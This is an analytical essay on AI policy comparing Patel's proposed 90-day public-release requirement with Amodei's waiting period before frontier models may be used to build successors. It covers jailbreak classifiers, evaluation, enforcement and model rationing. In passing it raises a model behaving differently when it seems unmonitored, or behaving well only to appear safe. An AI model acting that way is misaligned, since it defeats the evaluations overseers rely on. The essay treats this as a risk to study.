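Preventing jailbreaks is the clearest case of such work. A released model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of them patient and malicious. Inside the company, far fewer people use it, and the company knows who they are and can watch them or take away their access. Insiders are not always trustworthy, as Patel could point out. In October OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device or similar bug on its premises. But a company can defend against a few dishonest insiders without a classifier that recognises every dangerous question about biology.

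Patel's own argument also suggests that some safety work is needed only for release. He lists building the right classifiers among the tasks that make release slow, but they would not add to that work if a company already needed them to use the model safely for research. He might say that companies ought to build them anyway and are failing to. That may be true of software that monitors what AI agents do, but it is less convincing for software that screens strangers' questions.

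Some of the most important problems are therefore in both sets. In either case, a company needs to know whether the model tells the truth, stays within its instructions and behaves the same way when it appears to be unmonitored. This overlap is enough for Patel to show that a company should not treat internal research as the safe option, but he needs the full subset claim to show that releasing the model first would reduce safety only slightly.

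Ninety days without an incident would also be weaker evidence than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia, who found most of the essay convincing, doubted that a trouble-free period in public would be much evidence that a model was safe for building successors. Patel would allow the public version to refuse AI research, so the release would not test the model on the task that matters most. If Anthropic tested Fable on the public and then put Mythos to work, people would not have been using quite the same system. AI Futures Notes adds that a very capable model might behave well just to appear safe. Everyone would learn a good deal from a bad incident during the 90 days, however, and the company could not easily keep it private.

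AdamYedidia makes the best remaining argument, which is to take the smaller risk before the larger one. This argument doesn't depend on the subset claim, but it holds only if public release is the smaller risk. For a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, it may not be, because nobody can recall a virus, while a company can stop a research project if it notices the problem in time. The order Patel proposes makes most sense for models whose worst public misuse would do limited harm.

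If a company can't make a model safe enough to release, Patel's rule forbids it from using the model to build a successor, though it could still use the model for mathematics or medicine. Employees who want to stop the race might welcome this, while those who want to continue it privately would lose the option they prefer.

The rule would also tempt a company in a hurry to release its model as early as possible, perhaps before the safeguards were ready, because the 90 days begin only at release. Somebody would have to set a standard for the safeguards and check that each company met it. Regulators would also have to define public use, because a company could technically comply while charging so much that hardly anyone used the model. Companies already ration their strongest models. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in *AI #197*, a $200 monthly plan from Anthropic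 buys up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the company's standard prices, but only $2,460 worth of the more powerful Fable 5.2.

### Amodei's waiting period

The proposal Patel wanted to amend appeared on 30 November in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined a possible law on frontier AI with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of AI in general. Amodei wants the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The last part would include "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety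 concerns*).

Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successors without people but might be able to soon. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day wait. Work on security and alignment could start as soon as the company approved the model for internal use, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains.

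The three waiting periods would produce very different delays. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and needs four months to prepare safeguards, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos. It could start using the model to build a successor on these dates:

- **Anthropic's experiment:** 15 January.
- **Amodei's proposed law:** between 2 March and 1 April.
- **Patel's rule:** 30 July, which is 90 days after a release on 1 May.

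In this example, Patel's amendment to Amodei's idea more than doubles the wait. Most of the extra time goes into preparing the release, so the wait would shrink if developers built safeguards faster or lowered their standards.

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and waiting 90 days for each would add up to about a year and a half. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the developer could continue research with its older models while it waited.

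Hyperdimensional has the opposite fear, that talk of recursive self-improvement is turning into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI, which has long been normal in the field. It would still support laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. A waiting period does treat all such use alike, whether a model is running the research or only fixing an engineer's code. The author works for a company that the law would slow down, but that doesn't make the distinction between these uses wrong.

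Reports differ on what the essay said about holding back new releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today says that the company had put off the general release of some frontier models until it was better at detecting and preventing misuse. This narrower account fits the facts better, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The pause was therefore a conditional hold on certain models. Patel's objection applies to it because a hold on release does not by itself limit what the company does with those models internally.

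Two of Anthropic's other steps did affect internal work. It pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

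Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, provides some support for the delay. It mentioned a postponement of more than a month, and a company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement in a prospectus. No similar evidence exists for the 14 days.

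Patel's rule would be easier to check in one respect, since everyone can see when a model is released. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether the developer had used it to work on a successor before its release. To enforce either waiting period, evaluators would need to see which models a company's researchers are using and for what, and developers have been slowest to give this kind of access.
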